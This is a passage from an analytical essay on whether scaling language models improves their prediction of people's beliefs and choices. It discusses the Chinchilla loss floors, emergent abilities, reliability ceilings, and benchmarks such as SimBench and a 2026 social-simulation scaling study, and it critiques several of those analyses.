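The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original figure, but it puts Chinchilla only 0.16 nats above the floor instead of 0.25. The two formulas differ more for larger models. For a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, slightly below the corrected formula's floor.

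The fitted floor also depends on how one counts parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, though this made little difference to the main results. When they shifted every model's count up or down by as much as about 40 million parameters, the floor ranged from 1.565 to 1.897. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found errors in another popular fitting method, but these mainly affect how developers divide computing power between model size and data.

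### A floor for one mixture of text

Hoffmann and colleagues call the first term the "entropy of natural text", but they estimated it for one mixture of text. About 55% of that mixture came from web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia. Some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte to encode computer code, 0.68 for a collection of books and 0.87 for film and television subtitles. The first term would therefore probably be lower for a mixture with more code, even if no model understood people any better.

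The floor is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor, which would use everything the preceding text reveals, including what each character believes. A model that reached the floor would have learned everything about people that helps to predict that text, so the floor does not limit ability either.

Scaling formulas are also far too coarse to show whether a model has learned to track people's beliefs. In the earlier example of Tom's letter, tracking beliefs lowered the loss by about 0.00006 nats per token. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about 500 times that amount. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by about 0.017 nats, nearly 300 times the gain from tracking beliefs.

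### Sudden jumps in ability

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing up to a certain model size and then climb, so the smaller models' results give no reason to expect the improvement.

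In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps in scores as models grow come from the way researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that continuous measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes". Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores 3%, one that gets 90% right scores 35%, and one that gets 97% right scores 74%. A pass mark can produce an even sharper jump. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying skill rises gradually with size, but a pass-or-fail score switches from 0 to 1 when the skill crosses a threshold.

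This could explain part of the rise from 20% to 75% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Kosinski's false-belief test, where a model had to answer eight questions correctly to earn each point. If errors on the eight questions were independent, those scores would correspond to 82% and 96% accuracy on single questions, a much smaller rise.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Scores on eight tests improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the probability the models gave the right answer showed the same pattern,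 although that measure doesn't depend on a cutoff. For one of the eight tests with steady improvement, the models had to work out what was likely to happen next in an everyday situation, which is closer to predicting Tom than taking an exam is.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the point at which a given model makes the jump depends on luck. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. The models split into a group that had learned the method and a group that hadn't, even on a smooth measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A graph with one model at each size could therefore show a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed slowly. There was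 also a minimum depth, since no model with a single layer learned the method.

Something similar happens when models learn from ordinary text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten versions of each of five small Pythia models. All ten versions of the two largest models learned one of the tasks, continuing a repeated sequence, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each case the ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a checkpoint saved just before the jump gave it most of the ability.

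The mechanisms researchers have found for tracking beliefs also depend on attention to the right earlier token, so they may appear in the same way, though Baherwani and colleagues didn't test this. If these mechanisms do appear that way, one small model's failure on false-belief stories could be partly due to chance and would be weak evidence about what a larger model can learn.

Average loss predicts ability well only under some conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, and other research in which loss predicted ability well as long as the training text stayed the same. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), loss can fail completely to predict ability in situations unlike the training text. So even a very accurate forecast of the loss wouldn't show when a model will start to follow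 a plot in which several people are mistaken in different ways.

### Whether each task has its own ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that performance on different tasks levels off at different heights, and that for some tasks no amount of scale will bring it to perfection. Write *X* for the information a model has and *Y* for the output it should produce. Majumdar defines the task's reliability ceiling as

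R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the available information removes. For a sum it is 1, because the question determines the answer. For a medical diagnosis it may be lower, but more tests could raise it. For a poem, Majumdar thinks it can never reach 1, because what counts as right depends on taste.

The theorem follows from the data processing inequality. It applies equally to a person who has the same information, so it doesn't set a limit below human performance.

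The reliability ceiling also concerns individual outcomes, not populations. Suppose 70% of people in Maria's position confess and 30% don't, and nothing in the available information shows who will. The ceiling is then zero. But a model that predicts 70% will confess is exactly right about the group, which is what someone planning a survey or a policy would want to know.

Majumdar supports the argument by comparing the best scores on tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. On most of the writing tests, the top score was well below the maximum and the leading models had similar scores. However, Majumdar measures closeness only by the gap between the best and fifth-best scores at one point in time. Companies train their models in similar ways, which may explain why the scores are close, and a better method could raise them all.

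Majumdar adds that errors build up as a model writes. Majumdar assumes that the chance of an error at each step is *at most* ε, and concludes that a text of *L* tokens fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εL). But a flawless model meets that assumption and never fails, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If the chance were assumed to be *at least* ε, the result would resemble LeCun's formula and have the same weakness.

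### Surveys, choices and later lives

The most direct evidence about scale and social modelling comes from a study of July 2026. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested models on three kinds of prediction:

| Source of the data | What the model predicts | Variation in loss explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a group's answers divide among the options | 85% |
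| Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments | What a participant chooses next | 97% |
| Americans' Changing Lives | How a person answered a question in 2019, given earlier answers | 88% |

In the first task, the prompt might describe a working-class woman in rural Bangladesh, born between 1981 and 1996, who finished only primary school and considers religion very important. The model then predicts how people like her rate the importance of family. In a typical experiment from Psych-101, a participant repeatedly chooses one of four buttons and sees how many points it gives. The third task follows the same Americans over 33 years and includes questions such as how often they attend religious services or phone their friends.

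The percentages come from 85 models with between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, all with the same design and trained on the same collection of web text. Their computing budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. Ziems and colleagues describe the trend as

log(loss) ≈ β × log(C) + α

where C is the computing power and β is negative. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by the same fraction. These were base models, so their improvement must have come from learning to predict text. This is good evidence that next-token training teaches something about people's opinions and choices, and that more of it teaches more.

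To estimate what this would mean for accuracy, the researchers also tested 35 publicly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment with buttons and points, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much computing power. On the third task, the best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers, and they estimate that five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much.

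Some of their longer extrapolations are doubtful. For Myanmar, the lowest divergence between predicted and actual answers was 0.48, and they estimate that 83 times as much computing power would bring it close to zero. They get this by subtracting 0.25 from the divergence for every tenfold increase in computing power. But under the formula above, a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the divergence by 0.56, so 83 times as much computing power would leave it at about 0.16.

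Even a perfect model wouldn't score zero on this measure, because the survey sampled only some members of each group. The smallest groups had 30 respondents. On a question with four options, a model that predicted the whole group's percentages exactly would still diverge from the answers of 30 people by about 3 / (2 × 30), or 0.05, on average.

They also suggest an upper limit of 77% for predictions of the 2019 answers, which seems to come from extending a straight line between loss and accuracy until the loss reaches zero. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy would be 100%. The line must therefore bend somewhere, and 77% isn't a ceiling. The true ceiling is probably below 100% because of events that nobody could foresee, like those that upset the predictions about American families, but the study doesn't measure it. It also doesn't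 report how well people do on any of the three tasks, so it shows that models improve but not how close they are to human level.

### Where scale helped less

Whether a generally better model was also better at predicting opinions depended on the country. Among the 35 public models, scores on general tests explained 60% of the differences in how well they predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A likely reason is the amount of text about each country. In a billion-token sample of web text, Ziems and colleagues found 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar. Even so, predictions about Myanmar improved steadily with computing power in the 85 comparable models.

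Scale also made little difference to predictions in at least a third of the psychology experiments. In one, the payoffs of different options were related, so people could use what they learned about one to guess the value of another. More computing power didn't help the 85 models predict what people would do. Predictions were also unreliable in experiments on attitudes to risk, where the same person may choose differently from one session to the next, and in a study that included people with amnesia.

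The smaller models might have failed because they couldn't understand the instructions. To check, the researchers trained seven models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on data from the experiments. Larger models still did no better than smaller ones on four of the five most difficult experiments, though they did do better on two easier ones used for comparison. That makes it less likely that a shortage of training data explains the result.

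The flat line still doesn't establish a ceiling, because it may reflect the small size of the models. The largest of them was only 16 times the size of the smallest. Among the 35 public models, those with better general scores predicted choices better in the experiment with related payoffs, where computing power had made no difference to the smaller models. General ability explained 36% of the variation.

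Most of the experiments also differ from the task of understanding Maria and Tom. In many of them, each participant chooses alone between options to earn points. Predicting those choices requires some knowledge of how people learn and take risks, but not of what one person thinks about another.

### How closely models match groups of people

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 collections of data from people in more than 130 countries. The questions covered moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality and political opinions. Models had to predict what share of a group would choose each option, and their scores compared the error with that of a blind guess:

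score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of giving every option the same share)

Suppose 80% of people would tell Tom about the letter. A blind guess of 50% is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% is off by 20, a third less, so it scores about 33. In the benchmark itself, the denominator is the blind guess's average error across all the questions in a collection.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its predictions were clearly better than blind guesses but still closer to them than to people's real answers. Ten models scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores show little about what the best systems can do now. Within each family, larger models generally scored higher, and each doubling in size added a roughly constant number of points. Each further gain therefore requires a larger increase in size, but this pattern doesn't suggest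 that scores are approaching a maximum.

Chain of thought, which helps a lot with mathematics, made almost no difference here. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when it reasoned first, and Claude's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. The researchers suspect that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer such questions on instinct. Across eight models, scores correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.94) and much less with advanced mathematics (0.48). A system that is far ahead of people in mathematics may therefore not be nearly as far ahead in predicting what they will do.

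Models also did better on opinions than on choices. Even the best models did very badly, often worse than blind guessing, on data about manipulative attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and what people find funny.

### Experiments and persuasion

Social scientists often want to estimate an average treatment effect, which is how much a change affects people on average, such as how much a leaflet raises their likelihood of voting. According to Ziems and colleagues, Hewitt and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can forecast these effects for a wide range of social science studies. Forecasting an average effect doesn't require predicting any individual's response.

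Noise in the experiments limits how accurate such forecasts can appear. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a proposal from 40% to 43%, and an experiment compares 1,000 people who read it with 1,000 who didn't. The measured effect has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a model that correctly predicted a 3-point effect would often seem wrong by 2 points or more. Without an estimate of this noise, a mediocre score could come from either a bad forecast or a small experiment.

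Ziems and colleagues report that Hackenburg and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns from larger models in political persuasion. The models may have learned most of what they could about changing people's minds, or there may be few readers left whom any message could persuade. If the best possible message would persuade 5 readers in 100, a model that already persuades 4 can gain only one more, however much better it becomes at understanding people. Persuasion is also only one use of social modelling. Someone might understand Tom well enough to predict correctly that no argument will persuade him.

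### What could stop the improvement

A scaling curve can flatten even if no theorem limits how far it can rise. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, illustrates a known limit with attempts to reach the moon. Taller towers and hot-air balloons get closer to the moon, but physical laws prevent either from reaching it. Carlini knows of no such law for language models. He still expects something fundamental to prevent exponential progress from continuing, but says he has no idea what.

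He suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 might be a sign of a plateau, because it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests. But with the help of reinforcement learning, o3 then scored higher than GPT-4.5 on a general index of capability, despite having a slightly higher loss. The flattening he described affected one way of improving models, and reinforcement learning gave developers another.

The supply of text could run out. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can't get below a loss of about 1.89, however many parameters it has. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes nearly seven times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one method that a model with 10 trillion parameters would be best trained on 292 trillion tokens, almost 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Some good sources were already scarce in 2022,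 when Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia more than three times.

Training data could run short early for predictions about people's later lives. The best model in that test had trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Gaining five percentage points would require 1,000 times as much computing power, and if developers divided that increase evenly between model size and data, they would need about 115 trillion tokens.

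New kinds of training data could relieve the shortage. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model attempt hard problems, then trained it to do more of whatever led to correct answers. This method requires a way to check the answers. Developers can check some social predictions against records of what people bought, chose or said in a survey, but not a guess about why Tom was angry.

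More text also doesn't help much if it leaves out the people in question. Another trillion tokens of English web pages might contain very little about village life in Myanmar, or about how people with amnesia make decisions. In SimBench, models were worse at predicting the answers of a particular group than those of the general population. Scores fell by about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and about 1 point for men or women. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers picked questions on which groups differed most.

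### Training that narrows the range of answers

Training a language model to follow instructions can make it worse at predicting people's answers when they disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions that had this training. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, the training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions the base models did better.

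If half the population would forgive Maria and half wouldn't, next-token training favours a model that gives each answer a 50% probability. Training on ratings and rewards usually favours whichever answer people like best, so the model learns to produce that answer nearly every time. A chatbot that always recommends forgiveness may give good advice, but its answers are a poor guide to what people would do.

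On average, the extra training still helped the larger models. The researchers estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing the range of their answers. The comparison is imperfect because base models gave probabilities through their next-token predictions, while the others wrote out percentages.

Training a model on human choices is one way to preserve the variety. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama that Binz and colleagues trained on the experiments in Psych-101. On SimBench, whose tasks differ from those in Psych-101, Centaur did better than the base model and kept more of the spread in people's answers. But it scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary chatbot version of the same model. Learning to predict choices in laboratory experiments evidently carried over only partly to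 surveys and moral dilemmas.

Critics of this approach also doubt that such models reach their predictions the way people do. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence from Bowers and colleagues, among others, that language models often violate the constraints on human thinking. For example, a person who has pressed buttons for 100 rounds has forgotten most of the results, whereas a transformer can still use every one. This could affect accuracy in longer experiments, where people's choices depend on what they have forgotten.

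The narrowing results from how developers train chatbots, so developers could avoid some of it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches so that a model follows instructions well and still predicts the full range of human answers.
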